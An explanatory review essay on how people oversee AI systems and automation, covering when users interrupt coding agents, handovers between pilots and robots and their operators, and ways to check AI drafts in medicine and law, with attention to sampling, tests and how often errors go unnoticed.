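|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
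| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About a third of interruptions supplied context or corrections, which fits active monitoring well. Noticing that an agent is stuck takes much less attention, and users who interrupt because they have enough help to carry on haven't necessarily found a fault. Experienced users still step in, but the study can't show that they do so at the right moments. Constant attention is unlikely, since Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic report.

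The agent also started switches in control by asking for clarification, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, its questions increased faster than people's interruptions did. This suggests that the agent has some sense of when it is unsure, though complex tasks may also contain more choices to ask about. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as its planning mode may affect the numbers.

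On the public API, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People may be less involved in complex tasks because approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and because experienced users bring more of these tasks. Only 0.8% of all actions looked irreversible, so most mistakes should have been recoverable if someone found them.

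Most turns were too short to need watching, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back a little. The growth did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that people's habits and the product changed along with the models' abilities. Among the company's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so a fall in interventions can be a good sign, as a rise can.

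Anthropic concludes that rules should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively, and should not require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its point about the friction of approving every action is sensible. It limits the claim to software, where people can run and test the result. In law or medicine, checking the output may take as much expertise as producing it, and people may be slower to stop approving each step.

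### Most corrections come after the agent has finished

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset, contains almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public repositories whose developers had chosen to publish their logs. The September 2026 version covers several agents, but its analysis of interruptions uses only Claude Code sessions so that the results can be compared with Anthropic's.

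| Measure | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Person interrupts | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 4.5% of turns |
| Agent asks for clarification | More often than people interrupt | About 3% of turns |
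| Person objects after the turn | No figure | About 46% of prompts |

The two sources disagree about who stops the work more often. Anthropic found that the agent asked questions more often than people interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found the opposite and called the low rate of questions surprising. The rates in Baumann and colleagues' data stayed fairly stable over the eight months, so a sudden change in the product is not an obvious explanation. The two groups of users may work differently. The developers in the Baumann study were early adopters working on open-source projects, and 16% of all sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool.

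Baumann and colleagues found that people pushed back on the agent after it had stopped about ten times as often as they interrupted it. They counted a prompt as pushback if it corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also did most of their oversight after the agent had stopped. Waiting makes sense when a turn lasts 20 seconds, but much less sense when it lasts 55 minutes.

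The 46% figure is rough because a small AI model labelled the prompts, and it agreed with human judges about whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. Pushback also includes prompts from developers who changed their minds, so the figure does not measure how often the agent was wrong.

When people interrupted, they often did so just as the agent was about to carry out a plan. The command Claude Code uses to leave its planning mode made up 0.1% of all its tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. This is a good moment to interrupt, because the person has just read what the agent intends to do and the agent hasn't changed any code yet. Some of these interruptions may just be people rejecting a plan that the software had asked them to approve.

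People pushed back about as often in the 41% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. They stayed involved, but they may have been reacting mostly to faults they could see. Work on user interfaces, where mistakes are visible on the screen, had one of the highest pushback rates, at 74%. Security flaws are much harder to see, so a developer can object to half of an agent's answers and still miss the dangerous ones. An automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in code written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.15 where people and agents both contributed and 0.12 where people wrote everything. One rule about build settings accounted for a third of the findings, so the exact ratio may not hold for more serious flaws.

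The sample also leaves out sessions that developers abandoned without saving any code, so some failures are missing. The developers who took over most completely, by giving up on the agent and doing the work alone, are therefore the hardest to find in these records.

### What prompts a switch, and what it costs

*Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* examined what makes people switch roles, using "hand-and-brain" chess, in which two partners share each move. The "brain" names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides which knight to move and where. Eight players from a chess club each played a full game with an AI partner, choosing a role before every move. The researchers recorded over 400 choices and analysed 381. In 133 of those, the player switched roles from the previous move.

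Players switched more often in fragile positions, where a single move could decide the game, though the difference was small. Their gaze was also more spread out across the board before a switch. In interviews, many said they let the AI choose the piece when they had too many options or didn't know what to do, and chose it themselves when they wanted to protect a valuable piece or avoid a blunder. These are examples of contextual switching, in which people respond to the stakes and difficulty of the moment. The players weren't good at predicting their own behaviour. Only three of the eight played the roles they had said beforehand they would prefer.

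Players made worse moves after switching roles, losing an average of 0.43 of a pawn per move, against 0.33 when the role stayed the same. The direction of the switch made no difference. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* suggests that choosing a role was itself tiring, because players had to judge the position and imagine how the move would go under each arrangement. But players switched in harder positions, where they would probably have played worse anyway. The statistical tests also treated the 381 choices as independent, although they came from only eight people.

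The researchers then trained a model to predict switches from eye movements, facial expressions and the state of the game. Its accuracy was up to 65%, but players kept the same role in about 65% of the choices, so always predicting "no switch" would have done roughly as well. Software that hands over control when it detects that a person wants it still needs further development.

Research interviewers face a similar problem while talking to another person. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer follows a guide but invents follow-up questions on the spot. In *The Interviewer's Perspective*, Liu, Dai and McGrenere (2026) asked 18 people with interviewing experience to conduct three short video interviews each. They did the first without AI. In the others, an AI assistant either gave keywords when they pressed a button or offered complete questions automatically. A research assistant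 played the interviewee each time, though the interviewers didn't know this until the end.

Several interviewers felt that they gained control of the interview as a whole by giving up small tasks. Because the AI summarised answers, they could stop taking notes and think about where the conversation was going. Liu and colleagues call this an "agency paradox". Not every interviewer felt this way. One kept memorising everything even though the AI was taking notes. Another thought that losing the mental load meant losing control, and a third felt more scattered because she now had to manage the AI too. For these interviewers, taking notes was part of understanding the interview, and understanding is the step that people who take over late have the least time for.

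The AI also distracted the interviewers when they needed to concentrate. They could dismiss a poor suggestion at once, but had to compare a good one with the question they were about to ask. The keyword version took an average of 3.3 seconds to respond, long enough for an awkward silence in front of an interviewee who didn't know what the interviewer was waiting for. One interviewer wanted to keep control while she had a clear line of questioning and wanted the AI to make suggestions when she felt lost, so no fixed setting would have suited her for a whole interview.

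Interviewers asked an average of 5.8 follow-up questions without AI and 9.8 and 8.7 with the two versions of the assistant. Liu and colleagues describe the AI's contribution as an addition, because interviewers asked about as many questions of their own as before. But the assisted interviews lasted longer, and the interviewers' own questions per 10 minutes fell from 5.8 to 4.7 with keywords and 4.5 with complete questions. The interview without AI always came first, so practice may explain some of the differences. Interviewers reported feeling more in control, but the study didn't test whether they learned more from the interviewee.

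### When the software can take over too

In the chess and interview studies, people decided when control moved. Robotics researchers have tested what happens when the software can also decide. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built a robot with two modes. The operator either drove it with a joypad or clicked on a map and let it drive there on its own. Earlier experiments had suggested that operators switch modes because they prefer one, expect trouble ahead, or see that the robot is already doing badly.

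The software could detect only the last of these. It compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would achieve on a map without unexpected obstacles. The difference between them is the error, e. To avoid reacting to every brief pause, the software smoothed the error over time:

E(now) = 0.06 × e + 0.94 × E(previous).

In the first version, the software changed modes when E passed 0.07 metres per second. If the robot is stuck, e stays at its maximum of 0.1, and E takes 20 readings to rise from zero past the limit. A pause of one or two readings has little effect. Even so, the software switched far too often in a pilot test. The researchers replaced the fixed limit with a more gradual set of rules and programmed the software not to switch while the robot was reversing, since whoever was driving was probably trying to get out of a tight spot.

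Sixteen people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. At some points, noise in the robot's sensors made it worse at driving itself, and at others the operator had to solve puzzles while driving. The trip took an average of 419 seconds when only the operator could switch control between them, 392 when only the software could, and 374 when either could. People also found the work easier when the software could switch. But the same people had done the operator-only version seven months earlier, so they had already practised. When both could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per trip. The software's main benefit may have been that operators felt able to ignore the robot while they solved the puzzles.

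The advantage disappeared with a real robot. Twelve people used one to search part of a university building for hazard signs and for stuffed animals representing disaster victims. They took 366 seconds on average when they did all the driving, 328 when only they could switch control, and 350 when the software could switch it too. Only the difference between 366 and 328 seconds was statistically significant.

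Chiou and colleagues think the operator and the software were competing for control. An operator might steer towards a hazard sign to read it. The software, whose goal was still the middle of the room, would detect that the robot was going the wrong way and take over. The operator, who hadn't finished, would then take control back. When both could switch control, switches rose from 9 to 15 per trip, and the more often the software stepped in, the longer the search took. Struggling operators could also explain that link, since they would have triggered more switches.

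Each time the software switched modes, it sounded an alarm, spoke the name of the new mode and showed a message on the screen. The operators therefore knew who was driving, and the conflict arose because they disagreed with the decision. Announcing a switch prevents confusion, but it doesn't inform the software when a person has changed the goal.

Two later experiments gave the software more information about the operator. In *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021) used a webcam to detect which way the operator's head was turned. The older software sometimes handed the robot back to people who were busy with a puzzle, which frustrated them. The new version kept driving if the operator was looking elsewhere. With only eight participants, none of the measured differences was statistically significant.

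In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022), the software also estimated where the operator was trying to go, and left them in control if they seemed to be exploring something of interest. Thirteen people each tried the old and new versions in a simulated disaster site. Conflicts over control fell from an average of 9.9 to 4.8 per trial, and collisions from 1.2 to 0.2. The experimenters had to judge what counted as a conflict, but the participants' own counts fell by a similar amount. The task took about as long as before. In a narrow space, people had been hitting obstacles while trying to keep control, so reducing the conflict probably made the driving safer.

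Designers can also change when people step in by changing what the software shows them. In a simulated firefighting experiment with 72 people, participants took decisions back from the software more often when it showed them the consequences. Seeing the consequences should help people notice a reason to intervene, but it may not lead to better decisions, since someone who takes back a decision can still get it wrong.

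### How pilots hand over control

Cockpits have the most formal procedure for switching control. The US Federal Aviation Administration teaches pilots a three-part exchange. The pilot giving up the aircraft tells the other that they have the controls, the other confirms it, and the first pilot repeats it. They also check visually. The repetition means that neither pilot can assume a handover that the other hasn't noticed.

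Airline crews treat automation in a similar way. One pilot flies and the other monitors. When the autopilot or automatic throttle changes mode, the new mode appears on a display, and many airlines have pilots read it aloud and cross-check it. They check the display because pressing a button doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will do what the pilot asked. Pilots learn to switch to a simpler mode or fly by hand if the automation does something they don't understand. Taking over manually works only if they can still fly well by hand. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots practise flying by hand more, after it found an increase in handling errors. Bainbridge had warned about this loss of skill 30 years earlier.

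People can take over too late when they misunderstand what an automated system is doing. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three people died. US investigators found that the pilot flying had unintentionally switched off automatic control of the airspeed. The crew believed that the automatic throttle was maintaining their speed, but it was in a mode that did not do so. Because of this confusion, they did not try to abandon the landing until the aircraft was less than 100 feet up and too slow to climb away.

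On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected without warning, leaving the pilots in control. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. According to French investigators, the other pilot at one point announced that he was taking the controls, but the first pilot took them back almost at once without saying so. The two sidesticks on this aircraft do not move together, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. Like the robot operators and their software, the pilots overrode each other, but they had also lost track of who was flying.

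Coding agents rarely need a decision within seconds, but it can be just as unclear who is in control. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions studied by Baumann and colleagues, the agent passed at least one task to a subagent, another agent working for it. A developer who presses "stop" needs to know whether the subagents have stopped too. If the ticket developer starts repairing the test while a subagent is still editing the same file, each may undo the other's work. A line on her screen listing the agents still running and the files they can change would serve much the same purpose as the pilots' spoken exchange.

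## Checking what the AI has done

The ticket developer found the midnight bug by reading the date arithmetic line by line. She could also have written the calculation herself and compared the two versions, or worked out which day a late booking belonged to before looking at the agent's answer. She could have traced each rule in the code to the written plan, run a test, tried the filter on 50 old bookings or asked a second AI to look for faults. These methods catch different errors, and some take as long as doing the work by hand.

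### Redoing the work

The most thorough check is for a person to redo the whole task. Comparing their answer with the AI's can reveal omissions as well as errors, and it misses only the mistakes that both make. But redoing the task uses up all the time the AI saved.

People can end up redoing the AI's work even when they don't have the time. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops with 12 people who had experience marking student work in computer science or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI model's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most of them started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. Afterwards, all four groups said this had been inefficient. One participant knew that the job was to oversee the AI, but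 the layout of the answers brought back old marking habits. Others felt useless, bored or tired.

Checking an AI's work can take a long time even when little needs correcting. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts for 24 cases. They changed only about 8% of the content but did not report saving much time, because they also had to check the other 92%. Editing an AI's replies to patients may even take physicians longer than writing their own, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and physicians.

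### Comparing with a judgement formed beforehand

A person can also reach their own conclusion before looking at the AI's. The order matters because a wrong suggestion can mislead even very experienced radiologists, as an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?* found.

Professionals who form a judgement first must still decide what to do when the AI disagrees. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied this in three departments of a large American teaching hospital. Their fieldwork began in January 2019, so the software is now old, but the study is unusually detailed. They spent over 500 hours with 40 radiologists and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. In each department, the radiologists made their own judgement and then looked at the AI's result, which came without reasons. The two disagreed in most of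 the observed cases. Only the lung cancer department regularly used the conflicting results.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scans with many thin slices and adjustable contrast | Mammograms, sometimes with ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand, compared with a textbook |
| Workload | High | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each | Seven or eight of these among 40 to 50 other diagnoses a day |
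| Response to a conflicting AI result | Examined the marked area in detail | Glanced at it and usually dismissed it | Looked at the same X-ray and textbook again |
| Effect on the final judgement | Often changed it | Rarely changed it | Rarely changed it |

When the software marked a spot they had passed over, the lung radiologists zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. A spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that stops abruptly may be a nodule, a small growth that is sometimes cancerous. One radiologist, faced with three marks he had not expected, accepted two and rejected the third. Another quickly recognised two marks as pieces of bone. Lebovitz and colleagues call this kind of checking "AI interrogation". It let the radiologists test the software's result against the scan, but didn't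 show them how the software had reached it.

The breast radiologists had seen years of false alarms. When software marks harmless calcium deposits in patient after patient, a radiologist with three minutes per case has good reason to stop examining every mark, but will then also miss the one that matters. The radiologists also made little use of the software's output when it left an area they found suspicious unmarked, because they did not think they could cancel a biopsy on that basis.

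The bone-age radiologists had almost nothing further to examine. The software gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", while their textbook went up in steps of a year, and they could not tell where the extra precision came from. In published tests, the software had agreed with specialists in over 95% of cases on whether a child's bone age was normal. This is consistent with frequent disagreement at the hospital, because two estimates can differ by several months and both be in the normal range.

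Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists are more likely to question the AI when it can reduce their doubts, when they have time, and when they have other rich evidence to consult. The lung department had some advantage in all three, so a study of three departments cannot show which mattered most. The lung radiologists made better use of the AI as a second opinion, but the researchers lacked the patients' long-term outcomes, so nobody knows whether they found more cancer as a result.

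An organisation can instead ask another person to settle the disagreement. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation*, tested an arrangement in which a clinician decides without seeing the AI's answer. If the AI disagrees, a second clinician judges the case independently, and the majority decides. This was the most accurate method for MRI scans (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%). For heart tracings, showing the clinician the AI's advice from the start worked best, at 82%. Because the second clinician is consulted only when the first disagrees with the AI, the arrangement can't catch an error that both make.

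### Checking a draft against memory

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the record. The doctor who reviews the draft was in the room, so they can compare it with what they remember. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians in California who used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18%, invented information in 11.5%, and real information in the wrong place or about the wrong person in 9.3%. One draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. In 5.3% of drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it.

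Physicians left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data completely unchanged. That alone does not show carelessness, since about two-thirds of the assessed drafts had no errors to correct. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, but the figures don't show whether heavy editing reflects careful reading or dislike of the scribe's style.

The products have changed since 2024, but serious errors remain. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three scribes in use, found that these errors clustered in a few places. Doctors should closely check what the note says about allergies, medication, the patient's identity and the diagnosis they gave aloud. They should also look for examinations that could not have taken place in that consultation, and for plans recorded as completed, such as a heart tracing that a doctor had only proposed. Errors of this kind read normally,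 so skimming for odd sentences won't find them.

In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), Song, Park and colleagues tested how well physicians correct AI drafts. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds for writing to 32 for editing. Three other physicians, who did not know how each note had been produced, rated the notes for correctness out of 5. On average, they gave 4.20 to the notes written without AI, 4.38 to the edited drafts and 4.45 to the unedited drafts. Editing made the drafts more concise but, on average, very slightly less correct.

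One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the error, and the least experienced left it in. One error is not enough to establish a catch rate. The conditions also made errors easier to catch, because all six had written up the same patient shortly before and knew what the note should contain. A physician who starts from the draft would have less to compare it with and might need longer than 32 seconds.

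Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page draws attention to them. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, but that omissions may be particularly difficult to identify. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted none. Most of their editing was therefore filling gaps, though some of what they added may never have been said aloud.

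### Tracing claims to their sources

When a draft contains something the reader doesn't remember or never knew, they can look for the source. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes software that does this for summaries of hospital records. It splits a summary into single claims, each with a subject, an attribute, a value and a time, such as "The patient's potassium was high on Tuesday." The software labels each claim as supported or unsupported by the record, and a clinician reviews the labels. Experts judged 97 of 104 summaries clinically consistent. The remaining errors included missing times, values attached to the wrong attribute and claims the software failed to extract.

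Tracing a summary's statements back to the record catches inventions and misquotations but not omissions. To find omissions, the checker has to start from the record and check whether each important item appears in the summary, which takes longer because the record is longer. Tracing also relies on the record being right.

Lawyers trace claims when they check citations. They look up the case in a legal database or court records and read it to see whether it supports the argument. They then use a citator, an index of later decisions, to find out whether another court has overruled it. Looking up an invented case exposes it within a minute or so, but only someone who reads the decision will notice that the AI has misdescribed a real case.

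Professional rules required lawyers to check their work before they began using AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to AI and says that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task. In June 2025 the High Court in England ruled that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them.

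The court cases show how lawyers came to skip such a simple check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had supplied was real, much as the consultants had asked the AI to verify its own answer. ChatGPT wrongly answered that it was. A colleague signed the filing without reading the cases, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

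In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, a lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put the material into a brief without checking it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The court-appointed official handling the dispute discovered this when he looked up decisions that had interested him, and he ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. In one of the two cases behind the English ruling, a solicitor relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 decisions cited did not exist.

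In all of these cases, the people responsible for the document assumed that somebody or something else had checked it. Rules that put a lawyer's name on the filing made it clear whom to punish, but did not ensure that anyone checked it. These cases can't show how often lawyers' checks fail, because they include only the errors that someone caught. Citations of invented cases are probably over-represented, since an opponent or a judge can expose one just by searching for the case.

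Most of the German general-practice trainees in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* had received false or contradictory information or made-up references from AI. Some thought the risk of accepting an answer without enough cross-checking was greater in general practice, where doctors often have no colleague at hand to ask.

### What journalists want to keep

Journalists have to do more than confirm that a claim appears in a document, because the document itself may be wrong or misleading. For *On Controlled Change* (2025), Dodds, Yeung and colleagues interviewed 13 journalists, editors and managers at Dutch news organisations between May and August 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. One technology journalist objected to having AI summarise a 30-page investigation. "I get paid for thinking and critically reviewing documents," he said. Checking each claim in the summary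 would not replace reading the report, which is how he would notice what was odd or missing.

Others were more relaxed about routine work. One journalist pasted links into an AI tool to get a quick recap of the night's events in Ukraine, and asked it for story ideas. Newsrooms were writing guidelines, which one editor called a "living document" because views might change within six months. An editor-in-chief put accuracy and care ahead of speed.

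Dodds and colleagues call this approach "controlled change". They conclude that the journalists did not see AI as an inherent threat to their professional authority, because they expected to supervise it and decide what to publish. One interviewee thought that some stories would soon carry a note saying that a human had typed them, to tell readers that the writer had checked the facts and spoken to real people. Such checks would be a reasonable basis for authority if they took place. But the interviews record what journalists intended while most of them were still experimenting with AI, and nobody measured how many errors their checks caught.

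### Checking only some of the work

After trying to regrade everything, the participants in the grading workshops decided that it would be better to check selected answers. They suggested unusual answers and those with no marks or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worse, and the answers of students whom the AI had failed by giving them too few marks. One participant who concentrated on these students found the work more satisfying than the rest of his group did, because he might save somebody from an unfair result. Some participants suggested the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which is harder to defend.

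When they designed their own software, all four groups included ways to sort or group the answers, and two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each one. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors any of these approaches would find, so the belief that the AI does worse on extreme marks is still a guess.

Checking a random selection gives an estimate of how often the AI is wrong. Suppose 2% of its outputs contain an error and a reviewer checks 50 at random. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36%. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

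1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

If 2% of an AI's outputs contain errors, a reviewer who checks 50 at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one error. More than a third of the time, she would find none and might conclude that the AI makes no mistakes. She would need to check 149 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding an error. If 50 checks turn up nothing, the true error rate could still plausibly be almost 6%. These figures assume that she recognises every error she sees. If she notices only 80% of them, her chance of finding one in 50 checks falls to 55%.

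A small sample is more informative when errors are common. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* describes a project in which AI cut the median time for writing a rehabilitation discharge summary from 23 minutes to 10. A safety check of 11 summaries found at least one error in nine of them. This result would be almost impossible if only a fifth of all the summaries had errors, so 11 were enough to show that therapists had to keep checking the summaries.

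Sampling corrects very little by itself. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, 50 random checks will find one on average, and the other 19 will go out uncorrected. In Taylor and colleagues' study, if the 5.3% rate of serious errors held across all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts would be dangerous, most of them outside the sample. The sample was not random, since the physicians were volunteers and most assessed fewer notes than the researchers had asked for. The hospital learned from the sample that doctors had to keep reading every note.

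Checking a sample is sound when the organisation can tolerate the errors it misses, or can find and reverse them later. The reviewer must also be able to recognise an error, and the unchecked outputs must resemble the checked ones. Under the American Bar Association's opinion, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not necessarily read them all if she has already checked its summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. Sampling doesn't suit the citations in a brief, because there are only a few dozen, each takes minutes to check, and one invented case can ruin the lawyer's credibility.

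Reviewers can also combine risk-based and random selection. Suppose the riskiest 100 of the 1,000 outputs contain 12 of the 20 errors. Checking those 100 finds up to 12 errors, while checking 100 at random finds two on average. The reviewer should still check some of the remaining 900 at random, because otherwise she would never learn if she had misjudged which outputs were risky. She also has to start the checks again when the software changes, as hospitals would with a new version of the mammography software.

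### Running tests and asking a second AI

A test checks whether a program does what it should. It takes time to write but almost none to run again, so it is a good way to stop an old error returning. The ticket developer could add a test with a booking made at 11.50 at night, and every later version of the filter would have to pass it. But a test finds only the failures that its author thought of, so passing tests don't prove that the code is correct. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can cause errors in both.

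A second AI can read everything at little cost, but it finds some problems more reliably than others. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), AI models that evaluate clinical notes are good at verifying what a note contains but overlook what it leaves out. The researchers also audited 98 reference notes from two public datasets, which other researchers use as model answers. Every note differed materially from the transcript of its consultation in at least one place. An AI checker that looks accurate when compared with these notes may be reproducing their mistakes.

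Software designed to find omissions does better than a general-purpose AI judge. *OmitEHR* (2026) ranks items that may be missing from an AI summary of a hospital stay. Two clinicians each reviewed its top 10 suggestions for 25 summaries. Both agreed that 28% of the suggestions were meaningful omissions, compared with 7% for the general-purpose judge. At least one clinician confirmed 56%, compared with 33%. A clinician would therefore have to read 10 suggestions to find about three that a colleague would also accept. The clinicians disagreed about 70 of the 250 suggestions, so some of the software's apparent errors are differences of opinion about what belongs in a summary.

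Finding an omission helps only if the person then adds the missing item. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians reviewed summaries with and without AI flags, and took about 11 minutes either way. The main measure counted an omission as covered if the software had flagged it, whether or not the clinician acted on it, so a higher score would not show that the final summary was more complete.

### Controlling what becomes permanent

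Some people who oversee AI cannot read its work at all. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform was in real use and handled scheduling and payroll, among other things. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

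She described each feature and approved or revised the agent's approach before it wrote any code. The new code had to pass the project's tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the earlier conversation. She tried the result herself on a private copy of the platform, and nothing reached the live version without her approval. The coding agents could not reach the practice's live data. They could suggest lessons for later sessions, but she decided which ones to keep. For difficult decisions, she separately asked models from several companies the same question and compared their answers.

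She therefore controlled what entered production and what became a permanent part of the project, and left most of the rest to agents. This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. It worked less well for things she could know about only through other software:

| What the check indicated | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| The steps of a backup had taken place | Nobody had established that a usable backup existed |
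| An audit had reported no failure | The audit had stopped running |
| A report showed a reassuring pass rate | It left out checks that had returned no result |
| A task had failed and needed repair | The task was legitimate and simply took a long time |

The pass rate can be misleading when some checks return no result. Suppose 100 checks should run, but only 60 return a result and 57 of those pass. The report would show a pass rate of 95%, although only 57 of the 100 checks are known to have passed. The last failure in the table did the most damage because the monitor had the authority to act. It repeatedly tried to repair a working task, and the repairs disrupted the service.

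Ferris and Bonilla conclude from these incidents that a check should observe the outcome that matters, which for a backup means restoring it and seeing whether it works. They also say that there should be evidence that the check ran, that missing results should stay visible, and that a check should not be able to trigger a harmful action by itself when it is wrong.

The operator came to distrust tests that had only ever passed, so she had the agents deliberately recreate particular failures to confirm that the matching tests would fail. This is an easy way to measure what share of known failures the tests catch, but it doesn't detect failures that nobody has thought of. To look for those, the researchers compared her checks with four outside sources on security that she had not consulted. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, which is respectable for someone without training, but 15 recognised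 concerns had no check.

The case covers one operator and one platform, and Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that the platform was secure or complied with health privacy law. The agents that reviewed the code came from the same model family as the agent that wrote it, so they may have shared its blind spots. The operator could stop a change by withholding final approval, but for anything she could not try out herself, her decision depended on the quality of the reports she received.

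### How a result changes the next handover

When the operator confirmed a failure, she had the agent fix it, look for similar problems elsewhere and record any useful lessons. Many of the failures also became new tests. The checks therefore changed how later work was done, as the midnight bug did for the ticket developer.

This verification loop can go wrong, because people learn only about the errors they find:

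share of tasks with a detected error = AI's error rate × catch rate.

A developer who overestimates how many errors her check catches will underestimate the AI's error rate and give it riskier work. Suppose the AI makes an error in 20% of tasks and her check catches half of these errors, so she finds an error in 10% of tasks. If she believes that her check catches 80% of errors, she will conclude that the AI's error rate is 12.5%. Using the earlier figures for delegation, she would then hand over any task in which an undetected error would add less than 1,360 minutes of work, when the correct limit is 340 minutes.

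This is most likely to happen outside a person's own field. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, use the term "professional domain drift" for people's reliance on AI in areas where they cannot reliably judge its reasoning. They tested their proposed remedy only on AI models, but the danger follows from the formula, because someone who recognises few errors builds up a record of apparent successes.

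False alarms shift the allocation the other way. The breast radiologists had learned from experience that most of the software's marks were false alarms, so they stopped examining them closely and lost the chance to discover any that were real. The lung radiologists kept checking because a mark occasionally turned out to be real. Neither group routinely learned what later happened to the patients, so both adjusted their trust in the AI according to whether its marks seemed right at the time.

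A person can correct for this by occasionally testing how well their own checks catch errors. The ticket developer could redo one task in 20 from scratch, or ask a colleague to plant a few errors in the agent's code before she reviews it. If she misses half of them, she should read more carefully or hand over less, even if she has had few complaints.

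## When approval stops being a check

A person can go on approving an AI's work long after they have stopped examining it. The approvals look the same either way, so an organisation that relies on them may discover the problem only when an error gets through. There are several causes, and each shows itself differently:

| Cause | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| Repetition | People catch fewer planted errors as a session goes on |
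| Time pressure | People answer faster than they could have read the request |
| Fluent output | People accept wrong answers that they would have avoided working alone |
| Missing information | People approve an action without being able to say what it will do |
| Loss of skill | People do worse than they used to when the AI is switched off |

Because counting approvals reveals none of these, an organisation has to plant errors, time the answers, question people about what they approved, or watch them work without the AI.

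### What 1,053 testers approved

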